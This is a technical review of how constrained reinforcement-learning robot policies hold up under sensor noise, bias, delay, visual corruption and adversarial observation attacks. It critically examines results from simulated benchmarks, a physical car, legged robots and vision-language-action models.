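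*Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses neither the template nor the recorded costs. The attacker has recordings of the policy's behaviour and an environment in which to practise the same task, but doesn't know the policy's gradients or the safety rule.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from what a skilled policy avoids. Suppose a car always stays below 10 km/h although driving faster would earn more reward. A learner trained only for reward soon drives faster, and the difference suggests that speed is restricted. Training alternates between two steps:

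1. Train a learner policy $\pi_L$ to earn as much reward as the recorded policy $\pi_E$, without a higher cost under the current estimated constraint $\psi$.
2. Update $\psi$ so that it gives a high cost to what the learners have done and a low cost to what the recordings contain.

In symbols, the second step is

$$\psi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\psi}\ \sum_j\left(V_{\psi}^{\pi_{L,j}} - V_{\psi}^{\pi_E}\right) - R(\psi),$$

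where $V_\psi$ is the expected cost under the estimated constraint, $j$ runs over the learners trained so far, and $R$ is a penalty that discourages overfitting. The attacker also fits a model $\hat f$ of the robot's dynamics to the recordings. The attack then looks for an error $\delta$ within $\varepsilon$ that maximises $\psi(\hat f(s,\pi_L(s+\delta)))$, the estimated cost of the state that the learner's action would lead to.

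The method cannot distinguish a forbidden action from one that the policy never takes. If the car always turns left around an obstacle even though both sides are safe, $\psi$ may classify the right side as dangerous, and the attacker may waste effort pushing the car there.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated tasks, with 100 recorded episodes of each, but several of the tests were poor. On the Run task, a ball already had a cost of 146 per episode before the attack, which raised it only to about 180. The learner meant to imitate the ball earned almost four times its reward, so it clearly hadn't learned the same limits. For an ant with a speed limit, Fan and colleagues also tried a maximum-cost attack, guided by either the true constraint or the learned one. The cost was 23 to 25 in both cases, but it was 23.6 without any attack, so neither version had any effect. Fan and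 colleagues nevertheless take the similar costs under the two versions as a sign that the learned constraint works well.

The paper's own attack was much more effective against both ants. For an ant that had to stay on one side of a line, it raised the cost from 78 to about 500 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while four attacks that used the real policy's gradients left the cost below 150. For the ant with a speed limit, it raised the cost from 23.6 to more than 65, compared with less than 40 under the other attacks. On the Circle task, it raised a ball's cost from zero to about 70 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The imitation policy that supplied the gradients for that attack had a cost of 118 when it controlled the ball itself, so an imitation doesn't have to be safe to produce a harmful attack.

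With both ants, an attacker with less access therefore did more damage than four attacks that used the real gradients, but those four attacks may have been weak. On the ant that had to stay on one side of a line, a maximum-cost attack guided by the true constraint left the cost between 66 and 88, about the same as with no attack. The comparison also does not include random noise.

### When a stronger attack lowers the episode cost

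Episode cost can understate the harm of a strong attack because a robot that crashes early has less time to accumulate cost. On Circle, the cost counts only steps outside the safe strip, so losing control adds nothing to the total, although it would probably be the worst outcome for a real drone.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, critic-based attacks gave the drone on Circle a lower reward and a lower cost than the maximum-action-difference attack. Episodes ending early might explain this odd result.

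The same effect can make a good defence look bad. If a defence lengthens the average flight from 50 steps to 150 and cuts the violation rate from 40% to 20% of steps, the episode cost rises from 20 to 30.

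## Sensor noise, bias and tests on real robots

In simulation, ordinary sensor errors are often harmful even though no attacker chose them, and random noise alone can take a constrained policy far over its cost budget. The damage depends on how large the errors are and how long they keep pushing the robot in the same direction.

### How errors pass through the control loop

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list everyday causes of bad inputs: blurred camera images, a worn sensor mount that vibrates, software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, and heavier rain or fog than the designers expected. For a controller, the cause matters less than the pattern of the errors over time:

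- **Independent noise** is a new random error at every step.
- **Bias** is an error that stays the same, as in a speed sensor that always reads 0.05 too low.
- **Drift** is an error that builds up or wanders slowly.
- **Delay** means that the reading is correct but old.
- **Dropout** means that no reading arrives, so the software has to substitute something, such as the last value or zero.

The speed-limit example, with a target of 1.48 m/s, a limit of 1.5 and a budget of 5 violations in 300 steps, shows how these differ. Suppose that at each step the policy corrects a fraction $k$ of the gap it measures:

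$$v_{t+1} = v_t + k\,\big(1.48 - (v_t + \delta_t)\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the true speed and $\delta_t$ is the sensor error. Let $k$ be 0.2.

As before, a constant error of −0.05 takes the robot to 1.53. It passes the limit after only three steps.

If the error instead takes a new random value between −0.05 and 0.05 at each step, the policy reacts to only a fifth of each error ($k = 0.2$), and later errors often push the other way. The true speed therefore varies only $\sqrt{k/(2-k)} = 1/3$ as much as the error. The robot breaks the limit on about 2% of steps, or five per episode, which just uses up the budget.

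This averaging works only if the policy responds weakly to each measurement. With $k = 1$, each error passes in full into the next speed, and the robot breaks the limit on 30% of steps. The noise also has to be small compared with the distance to the limit. With $k$ at 0.2, doubling the noise to ±0.10 raises the share of steps over the limit from 2% to about 15%.

Drift acts like a slowly growing bias. If the speed reading falls another 0.001 below the true speed at every step, the true speed rises at the same rate with a five-step lag and crosses the limit after about 25 steps.

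The contrast between noise and bias is much larger for position, because many robots estimate their position by adding up speed readings. With ten readings a second, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s produce a typical position error of 12 cm after a minute, compared with 3 metres for a constant error of 0.05 m/s.

As the speed example showed, bias is dangerous in only one direction. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates this by placing the estimated state further inside the safe region than the robot really is. The controller then acts on an overestimated safety margin, and the robot leaves the safe region.

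Delay does no harm while the robot's speed is steady, but it can make the robot overshoot the limit when it accelerates. If the readings in the example are three steps old, a robot that starts from rest reaches 1.79 m/s and spends nine steps above the limit. Without the delay, it never exceeds 1.48 m/s. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) reports a similar effect for a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a point. With a noisy state estimate, the controller kept the Segway within that range at 40 updates a second, but failed at 20 and also failed when commands arrived 30 milliseconds late.

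When a sensor drops out, the harm depends on what value the software substitutes for the missing reading. If the sensor fails at 1.40 m/s and the software repeats that reading, the policy keeps accelerating and the robot crosses the limit on the seventh step, whereas if the software reports zero, the robot crosses it on the first. According to *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the organisers of a robot air hockey competition tested entries for this kind of fault by simulating loss of puck tracking. They also added observation noise and set limits on the robots' joint positions and speeds.

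### Random noise in simulation

Fan and colleagues included random noise as a control in their study of demonstration-guided attacks. At each step, they added an independent error to every coordinate of the observation, drawn uniformly from −0.10 to 0.10 in raw units. They tested standard PPO-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives the average cost over 20 episodes of up to 300 steps each. Its last row shows an attack of the same radius that used the real policy's gradients.

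| Perturbation | Car, Circle | Car, Run | Drone, Circle | Drone, Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Attack with the policy's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

Liu and colleagues had trained the policies with a cost budget of 5. Noise raised the cost of all four to more than twice that budget, and the cost of the drone on Run to about 26 times. Noise did between a sixth and a half as much damage as the attack. The policies can therefore become unsafe without an adversary, although an adversary makes them much less safe.

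On the drone's Run task, noise was more harmful than some deliberate attacks. The version of the attack that relied only on the attacker's own models produced a cost of 65.6, about half the cost under noise of the same radius.

These results could still be consistent with independent errors averaging out. In the speed example, noise of ±0.10 caused violations on 15% of steps even with a gentle policy, close to the 11% for the car on Run. A neural network may respond much more steeply than that policy, and a drone has little time to recover from a wrong action. Testing a constant bias of the same size would show how much the averaging helps, but Fan and colleagues did not do this.

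An error of 0.10 is about 7% of the speed limit on Run, which is plausible for a poor estimator but large for a good speed sensor. Real errors would also rarely affect every coordinate equally. The figures show that random errors of this size are enough to cause violations, but not how often a robot with a particular sensor would break its limits.

### Fuz-RL and white observation noise

In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on Safe-Control-Gym, a set of simulated control tasks. A cart had to keep a pole within 0.2 radians of vertical, and a quadrotor had to stay between two heights. Each system had to hold a position in one task and follow a path in another. They added white noise (independent, normally distributed errors) to the observations. They tested noise in the actions and in the dynamics separately.

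Fuz-RL trains its critics using copies of each next state with several strengths of random noise added. It estimates the value of each copy, then combines the estimates using learned weights that give more influence to low rewards and high costs. The policy therefore trains against pessimistic estimates, without a search for the worst case.

Wan and colleagues added this to three methods: PPO-Lagrangian, Conservative Update Policy (CUP) and CPPO, a version of PPO that focuses on the worst outcomes. They also compared it with RAMU, an existing robust method. Each cell gives the average reward under observation noise, then the share of violations:

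| Method | Pole, hold | Pole, path | Quadrotor, hold | Quadrotor, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45 / 40% | 70 / 35% | 164 / 13% | 218 / 48% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with Fuz-RL | 47 / 34% | 91 / 38% | 161 / 7% | 200 / 28% |
| CUP | 32 / 29% | 59 / 28% | 139 / 5% | 151 / 4% |
| CUP with Fuz-RL | 40 / 26% | 61 / 24% | 142 / 5% | 175 / 4% |
| CPPO | 41 / 47% | 87 / 42% | 131 / 9% | 152 / 77% |
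| CPPO with Fuz-RL | 59 / 32% | 93 / 31% | 156 / 7% | 168 / 47% |
| RAMU | 35 / 49% | 67 / 22% | 146 / 6% | 176 / 5% |

Fuz-RL lowered the share of violations in 9 of the 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in 2 and raised it in 1. Many of the differences on the pole tasks are smaller than the standard deviations, which are around 10 percentage points. The improvements on the quadrotor's path task are much clearer, but the choice of base method matters more there than adding Fuz-RL. CUP without Fuz-RL broke the limit 4% of the time, compared with 28% for PPO-Lagrangian with Fuz-RL.

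The table has no results without noise, so it doesn't show how many of these violations the noise caused. CPPO broke the limit on the quadrotor's path task 77% of the time with observation noise, 72% with action noise and 73% with dynamics noise. These similar rates suggest that the policy would be unsafe with accurate observations too.

The strength of the noise is also unclear. Wan and colleagues write that they scaled standard normal noise by factors from −1 to 1, but their table of settings lists standard deviations of at most 0.1. For the pole's angle, the largest standard deviation would be five times the safety limit according to the text, but half the limit according to the table.

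Their theorem does not cover this test either. It shows that Fuz-RL is equivalent to training for uncertain transitions, where the policy sees the true state. The evidence for any protection against false observations is therefore experimental.

In another test, on a simulated power grid, the controller had to keep the grid's frequency within 0.2 Hz of 60 Hz, using measurements with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz. PPO-Lagrangian had a violation share of 17%, and Fuz-RL reduced it to 14%.

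### A physical car on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues also tested their attack on a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot drove 300-step segments around an indoor track, always from the same starting point. Its policy was trained on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian, under a cost limit that allowed speeding on 5% of steps.

An encoder compresses each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy uses these, together with the measured speed and turning rate, to set the throttle and steering. The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1. The attacker chose the changes using models it had learned from recordings of safe driving.

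The reward for speed rises until the robot reaches 0.36 m/s, which is also the speed limit, and then stays flat, so the reward encourages the policy to drive right at the limit. Without an attack, the policy exceeded the limit on 4.2% of steps, close to its budget.

In scoring the test, Fan and colleagues added a limit on the turning rate, set so that normal driving would exceed it about 5% of the time. They also counted every step that the robot failed to drive after leaving the track. The cost in the table is the total divided by 300:

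| Perturbation with ε = 0.1 | Segments that left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Demonstration-based attack | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Largest squared change of action, attacker's own models | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change of action distribution, attacker's own models | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Attack with the policy's own cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
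| Demonstration-based attack, policy's own gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Largest squared change of action, policy's own gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

The demonstration-based attack made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 segments, while random noise did so in none of five. Five segments are too few to show that noise is harmless, since even a true exit rate of 45% would have about a one in twenty chance of producing no exits. Another nine segments with random noise at ε = 0.2 also had no exits, which makes a rate that high unlikely.

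The difference between the attack and the noise is still clear. If both were equally likely to cause an exit, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. That calculation treats the segments as independent, but Fan and colleagues pooled them from four sessions on two days and did not alternate the conditions. Changes in battery or lighting could have affected some conditions more than others. The test also covers only one policy, one robot and one track.

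The cost figures mostly reflect lost driving time. The median segment under the attack lasted 93 steps, and a robot that leaves the track at that point has a cost of at least 69%, even if it never exceeded the speed limit. The cost budget in training did not cover leaving the track, which was penalized by 10 in the reward. The experiment therefore shows that small changes to a policy's inputs can make a real robot leave the track. It is weaker evidence that these changes make the robot exceed its cost budget, and it doesn't reproduce the simulated cases in which violations rise while reward stays high.

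The number of inputs may explain why random noise did so little here. Suppose the steering responds equally strongly to all 130 inputs. An attacker can choose the sign of every error so that they all turn the wheels the same way, whereas random errors mostly cancel. The attacker's effect is then about 20 times the typical effect of uniform noise with the same radius. For a simulated car with seven readings, the ratio would be less than five.

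Random noise in the encoded numbers is also a poor imitation of a real camera fault. A dirty lens or a change in lighting would probably shift many of the numbers together and keep them shifted across frames, so it would act more like a bias. The zero exits under random noise are therefore not evidence that the robot can handle corrupted images.

Fan and colleagues changed the encoder's output numbers rather than attacking the camera itself. An attacker could do this only from inside the robot's software. Someone who could only put objects in front of the camera would need a physical pattern that the encoder converts into the right errors.

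### Other evidence from hardware

Hardware tests that isolate the effect of observation errors on a constrained policy are extremely rare, and the ROSMASTER R2 experiment may be the only one. Other experiments simply run constrained policies on real robots. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, constrained policies controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid and flew a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without collisions. A successful flight shows that the policy could tolerate the errors present during that flight, but not how much larger an error it could tolerate.

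The best measurements of estimator error come from safety filters rather than trained policies. A filter passes on a controller's command if the command is safe and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe one. Standard filters use the estimated state as if it were correct, so they fail in much the same way as a policy that does the same with its observations.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) drove a real Segway towards a boundary 2 metres away and estimated its position with a camera. With a standard filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the Segway itself crossed the boundary after 6.7 seconds. In a simulation where the estimate was always 0.4 metres short, the Segway crossed after 3 seconds. A filter that allowed for errors of up to 0.4 metres kept it safe in both settings.

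In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022), a Crazyflie quadrotor slowed down as it approached a physical barrier but still crashed into it. A controller that accounted for uncertainty in the state estimate avoided the crash.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports ten trials with each of two filters on a four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways bias of 15 cm. The robot entered the forbidden area around an obstacle in three trials with the standard filter and in none with a filter that allowed for the errors. Ten trials per filter are too few to rule out chance, but motion-capture recordings show how the failures happened. On one run, the added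 bias should have steered the robot clear of the second obstacle, but the robot collided with it because natural drift had left the robot further along its path than it had estimated.

In their quadrotor simulation, the risk of a violation rose sharply with the size of a constant bias. With the standard filter, collisions or other violations occurred in 0.1% of 1,000 flights when the bias limit was 0.1, and in 17.7% when it was 0.3.

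Training with random noise may not prepare a policy for drift. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1 to perform a Japanese festival dance. A policy trained with zero-mean noise followed its drifting position estimate, and it completed the routine only on a foam mat with someone steadying the robot by hand. After further training with noise that included drift, the robot danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without support. The trials differed in floor and session, and they measured falls rather than violations of a cost limit. The result is still consistent with the control-loop argument, because a policy trained only on errors that cancel out has not been trained to discount a persistent one.

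*Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) reports that larger errors in a legged robot's estimated velocity did not necessarily make it follow speed commands less accurately. The paper suggests that the policy could compensate because it also received the recent history of the joints, which gave it other evidence about the robot's motion. The experiment did not include a safety limit.

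Many hardware results reflect both observation errors and other differences between simulation and reality. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, found that a safety-trained walking policy broke its limits 10.04 times a second on a real Unitree H1, compared with 3.14 times in simulation. Most of the violations were of torque limits, and the mass in the robot's official model was off by more than 8 kg. This gap is poor evidence about sensor error, because even with perfect observations, a policy could command too much torque on a robot heavier than its model.

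Two quadrotor studies don't separate the effects of observation errors from those of errors in the dynamics. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) attributes small violations to modelling errors and changing observations together, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) adds noise to both the dynamics and the observations. To isolate the effect of the observations, an experimenter could run the same policy on the same robot twice, once with its onboard estimate and once with accurate motion-capture readings. The mass, motors and floor would be the same in both runs, so any consistent difference in cost would come from the observations.

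## Camera images, corruption and visual distractors

A camera supplies thousands of pixel values instead of the few sensor readings in the earlier examples, and a neural network has to locate the hazards from those pixels. A change in lighting can make the network misjudge where the hazards are, even though it doesn't move the robot or any obstacle. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) changed the lighting around a simulated robot that had learned to avoid obstacles under a cost constraint. The robot's success rate fell only from 34% to 30%, but its average episode cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7. Such cost measurements are rare because most experiments on visual change measure only reward or task success.

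### From pixels to actions

A vision-based constrained policy chooses each action in three steps:

1. The camera produces an image $x$, which is a grid of colour values.
2. An encoder compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state $z = f(x)$.
3. The policy chooses an action from $z$. During training, the reward and cost critics often read the same $z$.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses this design for a set of tasks built on the video game Doom. It shrinks each image to 128 by 72 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the network reduces the resulting 27,648 numbers to 512. A recurrent layer carries information from one image to the next, so the policy can still respond to an object that has left its view.

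If two images give the same latent state, the policy has to treat them alike, and so does any cost critic that reads that state. Once the encoder has lost a hazard, later layers can't recover it from that image, so a cost critic that shares the policy's encoder can't detect the hazard either.

An image error can hide a hazard. If a red line 3 pixels wide marks the edge of the safe area, blur that averages over 9 pixels leaves the line with at most a third of its contrast. An error can also create a false hazard, for example when the encoder represents a shadow as a hole in the floor. The robot may then stop, which usually only lowers its reward, or swerve into a real obstacle.

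Glare can make an obstacle look farther away than it is. In an image 128 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans about $64w/d$ pixels near the centre. An obstacle 30 cm wide and 2 metres away spans 9.6 pixels. If glare hides one pixel on each side, it spans 7.6, about the same as an identical obstacle 2.5 metres away. A policy that judges distance by size would then brake about half a metre too late.

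Camera position matters in the same way. From a camera 30 cm above the floor, the base of that obstacle appears 8.5 degrees below the horizon. If the camera mount sags by 2 degrees, everything moves up in the image, and the base appears where it normally would if the obstacle were 2.6 metres away. This error acts like the constant bias in the speed-limit example.

### What the encoder learns to keep

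An encoder learns from the errors of the networks that use its output. In one group of agents in *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), the encoder learned only from the reward critic's errors. That is reasonable in a task without costs, but in a constrained task the same design would not train the encoder to represent a hazard that doesn't affect reward.

Training the encoder through the cost critic as well should help, but hazards may be too rare to have much influence on what it learns. Suppose the encoder has room for one more feature, either the position of the goal or that of a hazard. Leaving out the goal adds 4 to the squared error of the reward estimate in every image. Leaving out the hazard adds 25 to the squared error of the cost estimate, but only in the 2% of images where the hazard is in view, so the average increase is 0.5. An encoder that minimises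 the sum of the two errors therefore keeps the goal. It would keep the hazard instead only if the cost error had more than eight times the weight of the reward error.

Real encoders have hundreds of features, so the competition between reward and cost is less severe than in this example. Training a small network to predict the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state alone can reveal the problem. If the network fails even on clean images, the encoder has probably discarded the information.

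### Four kinds of visual change

**Corruption** degrades the image through blur, noise, poor lighting, rain or fog. **Distractors** are backgrounds or objects irrelevant to the task. **Camera shifts** change the viewpoint. **Adversarial pixels** are small changes to the image that an attacker computes to mislead the network.

New lighting or a new background changes the physical scene, but it still counts as an observation perturbation if it doesn't affect the reward, the cost or the robot's motion. An unfamiliar box on a distant shelf would count, but a box in the robot's path wouldn't, because the robot can hit it.

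The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is a suitable measure only for adversarial pixel changes and mild noise. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a black object against a white wall can change from 0 to 255, the full range. A per-pixel limit wide enough to allow this would also allow every possible image. Researchers therefore usually describe visual changes by type and strength. *VIGOR* (2026), for example, tests seven types, including changes to the robot's colour, the camera's position and the direction of the light.

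The large number of inputs in an image strongly favours an attacker who changes pixels. The earlier calculation gives an attacker about 20 times the effect of random noise for the physical car's 130 inputs, and about 290 times for 27,648 inputs. Robustness to camera noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to an attack. The attack on that car changed the encoder's output, so it didn't test the effect of changing pixels.

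### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues built the Distracting Control Suite in 2021 to test how well agents cope with irrelevant visual changes. They added three kinds of distraction to six standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk:

- **Camera:** the viewpoint moves around the robot, closer to it or further away, and can also tilt.
- **Colour:** every object in the scene changes colour.
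- **Background:** frames from real videos replace the plain backdrop.

Each distraction has an adjustable strength and can stay fixed for an episode or change during it, while the physics of the task never changes.

Agents trained on clean images coped best with new colours and worst with new backgrounds. The best methods lost half their score when colour changes reached a strength of 0.6 out of 1. Camera changes had the same effect at a strength of 0.2, which allows each camera angle to change by up to 18 degrees. A new background halved the score when it was blended in at less than a tenth of full strength.

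Stone and colleagues then combined all three distractions and used them in training as well as testing. They compared SAC, the method behind SAC-Lagrangian, with QT-Opt, which learns a reward critic and searches for the action with the highest estimate. The table gives average scores over the six tasks. "Cropping" means that training used randomly cropped copies of the images.

| Method | No distraction | Easy, fixed | Easy, moving | Medium, fixed | Medium, moving |
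|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with cropping | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with cropping | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

At the medium level with moving distractions, the methods performed barely better than an agent whose camera pointed away from the scene. The distractions also did more harm together than expected from their separate effects. At the easy level with moving distractions, QT-Opt with cropping kept 80% of its score under camera changes alone, 97% under colour changes alone and 87% under new backgrounds alone. It would have kept 68% under all three if these effects were independent, but it kept only 42%.

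These scores measure reward, and the tasks have no cost. A robot can lose much of its reward and still be safe, as the reward-lowering attacks showed. The suite can therefore show that an encoder is fragile, but not whether the resulting behaviour is unsafe. Researchers still use it to compare methods for ignoring distractors, as in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026).

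### Benchmarks with camera input and costs

HASARD measures cost in six Doom tasks that give the agent a first-person view. The costs include stepping on lava, falling too far and hurting bystanders. In the Remedy Rush task, the agent earns reward for collecting health items and incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. At the two harder levels, the lights go out periodically. The agent can then stand still, rely on memory or look for night-vision goggles, which turn the whole image green.

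Policies trained with the method of Stooke and colleagues kept their cost close to 5 at all three levels, but their reward fell from 38 to 33 and then to 14. Darkness is only one possible reason for the drop, because the harder levels also have fewer health items and more harmful ones. The policies were trained in the dark at those levels. The results therefore show that training can keep cost under control when it includes the visual change, but not how a policy would behave in darkness it had not been trained in. Turning the lights off for a policy trained only at the easiest level would test that.

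Ji and colleagues offer camera versions of their Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with either colour images or colour plus depth (the distance to the surface at each pixel). The scenes look more realistic than the simple shapes of the original Safety Gym. Their main comparison of training methods has no separate results for camera input. The Distracting Control Suite trains a policy under one set of visual conditions and measures its reward under another, but neither Safety-Gymnasium nor Safety Gym changes the visual conditions between training and testing in its main evaluation.

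### Constrained vision-language-action models in new lighting

The clearest cost measurements come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *SafeVLA* (2025) trains such a model with a cost constraint and reports 83.58% less cost than the best earlier method, with a slightly higher success rate. It also reports that the safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar visual conditions, and the project page describes the impact of these conditions as minimal.

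Tayal and Nambi tested this training method again in comparison with their own, ShieldVLA. A simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to cross a cluttered room. A Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, had to reach a place or fetch an object in a simulated home. The policies never saw the test lighting, which was either dim or warm, during training. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average episode cost:

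| Task | SafeVLA, normal light | SafeVLA, new light | ShieldVLA, normal light | ShieldVLA, new light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot, navigation | 34% / 14.6 | 30% / 22.7 | 54% / 6.9 | 59% / 5.7 |
| Stretch, navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 59% / 2.33 | 68% / 1.44 | 64% / 0.91 |
| Stretch, fetching | 34% / 8.98 | 32% / 8.33 | 49% / 5.50 | 45% / 6.33 |

SafeVLA's cost rose by 55% on the TurtleBot task and 28% on the Stretch navigation task, and fell by 7% on the fetching task. The success rate barely changed in any of them. (Tayal and Nambi also tested new colours, but those tests can repaint the obstacles and so change the hazards themselves.)

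An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation, so all of the cost comes from failed episodes. Dividing the average cost by the failure rate shows that a failed TurtleBot episode had an average cost of about 22 in normal light and 32 in new light. The success rate does not reflect this increase because it counts every failed episode the same, however high its cost.

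The new lighting also removed the apparent benefit of constrained training on the TurtleBot task. A model trained without constraints had a cost of 22.2 in normal light, about the same as SafeVLA in new light. The unconstrained model might also do worse in new light, so the two may not be equally dangerous under the same conditions. On the Stretch navigation task, SafeVLA kept most of its advantage, with a cost of 2.33 in new light compared with 13.2 for the unconstrained model in normal light.

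These results don't fit well with a claim of minimal impact, at least for the TurtleBot. But that robot was not part of SafeVLA's benchmark, and the people who ran the new test were promoting a competing method. Lighting had a much smaller effect on the two Stretch tasks, which do come from SafeVLA's benchmark.

ShieldVLA trains a safety critic to estimate the worst future safety margin, whereas ordinary cost critics estimate the total cost. When the critic predicts that the robot can still stay safe, training updates the policy only to increase reward, and otherwise only to improve safety. The critic learns from an existing vision-language model, which scores each training image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it.

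These graded scores should help an encoder learn to represent obstacles well before a collision, but they didn't always make the robot safer. Compared with labels that record only whether the robot has collided, they lowered the cost on both Stretch tasks. On the TurtleBot task, they raised the cost from 2.8 to 6.9 and the success rate from 31% to 54%, apparently because the robot trained on collision labels had often been too cautious to finish the task.

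ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every lighting condition. Tayal and Nambi say this is because the safety critic becomes more pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions and steers the policy towards recovery. That can't be the reason, because the critic affects the policy only during training and the finished robot runs without it. A more likely explanation is that ShieldVLA's policies had learned to keep further from obstacles, which would leave more room for visual errors. Comparing the robots' distances from obstacles in normal light would test this.

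It is also unclear whether new lighting made ShieldVLA safer on the two navigation tasks. Its cost fell by 1.2 on the TurtleBot task and 0.5 on the Stretch navigation task. These drops are larger than the standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2 found by retraining with different random seeds and testing in normal light, but there is no obvious reason why dimmer light would make a robot safer.

Other work on these models measures task success but not cost. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 kinds of perturbation and improves on the task success of two standard models by 12.6 and 10.4 percentage points. These gains may not mean lower cost, since the TurtleBot results show that success can stay nearly constant while cost rises by half.

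### Image augmentation and masks

Image augmentation trains the policy on altered copies of its images so that it learns to act the same way on all of them. Stone and colleagues found that random cropping tripled SAC's reward on clean images and roughly doubled it under easy, fixed distractions, but they did not measure cost.

Image alterations used to train a constrained policy need to leave the hazards recognisable. If red floor is dangerous and grey floor is safe, training on randomly recoloured images teaches the encoder to ignore the difference. Another common alteration, blending in a second picture, can completely cover a small obstacle. The cost critic is then trained to give the same estimate whether or not the obstacle is visible. Weaker alterations or a check that hazards remain visible would avoid this, but the designer has to know what the hazards look like.

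A mask removes the parts of an image that the policy supposedly doesn't need. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, compute theirs from a depth image:

$$x_{\text{masked}} = x_{\text{RGB}} \odot M(x_{\text{depth}}),$$

where $M$ gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the colour image by these weights pixel by pixel. Changes in colour and brightness don't affect the simulated depth image, so the mask stays the same when they occur. In the hardest visual conditions, the method kept 80% of its training reward on average over four robot-arm tasks. Five other methods kept between 24% and 34%.

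Pham and colleagues didn't measure cost, and their mask learns only from the reward signal. In one example, where the arm has to lift a cube, the mask keeps 16% of the image, mainly the gripper and the cube. If a fragile vase stood next to the cube and knocking it over didn't affect the reward, training would not favor keeping the vase in the image. Masking could then make the policy more reliable at its task but also more dangerous. An obvious change would be to train the mask through the cost critic as well, although rare hazards would still have little influence on it.

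*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps the pixels that most affect the value estimate to check whether an agent focuses on the relevant parts of the image. With complex video backgrounds, standard SAC often did not. For a constrained policy, maps from the cost critic would be more useful, because a map from the reward critic could look correct while leaving out every hazard.

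### Segmentation and depth

In one test, Tomilin and colleagues simplified the policy's images by painting each type of object in a single fixed colour, using perfect labels from the game. Reward rose by 21% and cost stayed about the same. This is one of the few visual remedies with a cost result, but a real robot would have to produce the labels itself, and a mislabelled hazard could be worse than a blurred one. The test also involved no visual change between training and use.

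In a second test, they added depth to the colour image in a task where the agent climbs down into a cave and long falls count as cost. Reward rose by 34%. They used PPO without a constraint and reported only the reward, which depends on how far down the agent gets. The gain could therefore have come from safer climbing or from longer falls.

Depth is most useful for obstacles that protrude from their surroundings. It can't distinguish a danger zone painted on a flat floor from the safe floor around it, so a policy still needs colour to detect such hazards. Real depth cameras also add errors, and Pham and colleagues had to filter their camera's depth images before using them on a physical arm. Safety-Gymnasium provides both colour and depth images, so it would be well suited to measuring the cost of the same constrained policy with and without depth, in normal and changed lighting.

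### Distractors in world models

A world model predicts what the camera will see after a series of actions, so a robot can compare plans before it moves. Distractors can spoil these predictions. *MInCo* (2025) reports that Dreamer, a well-known world-model method, does much worse at its tasks when the background moves. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a world model trained on clean images to help a policy adapt to distractions, and its method did better than the competing methods on every task where something blocked part of the view. Both results measure task performance, not safety costs. A model that fills in a blocked area with what it usually saw there may leave out an unusual hazard.

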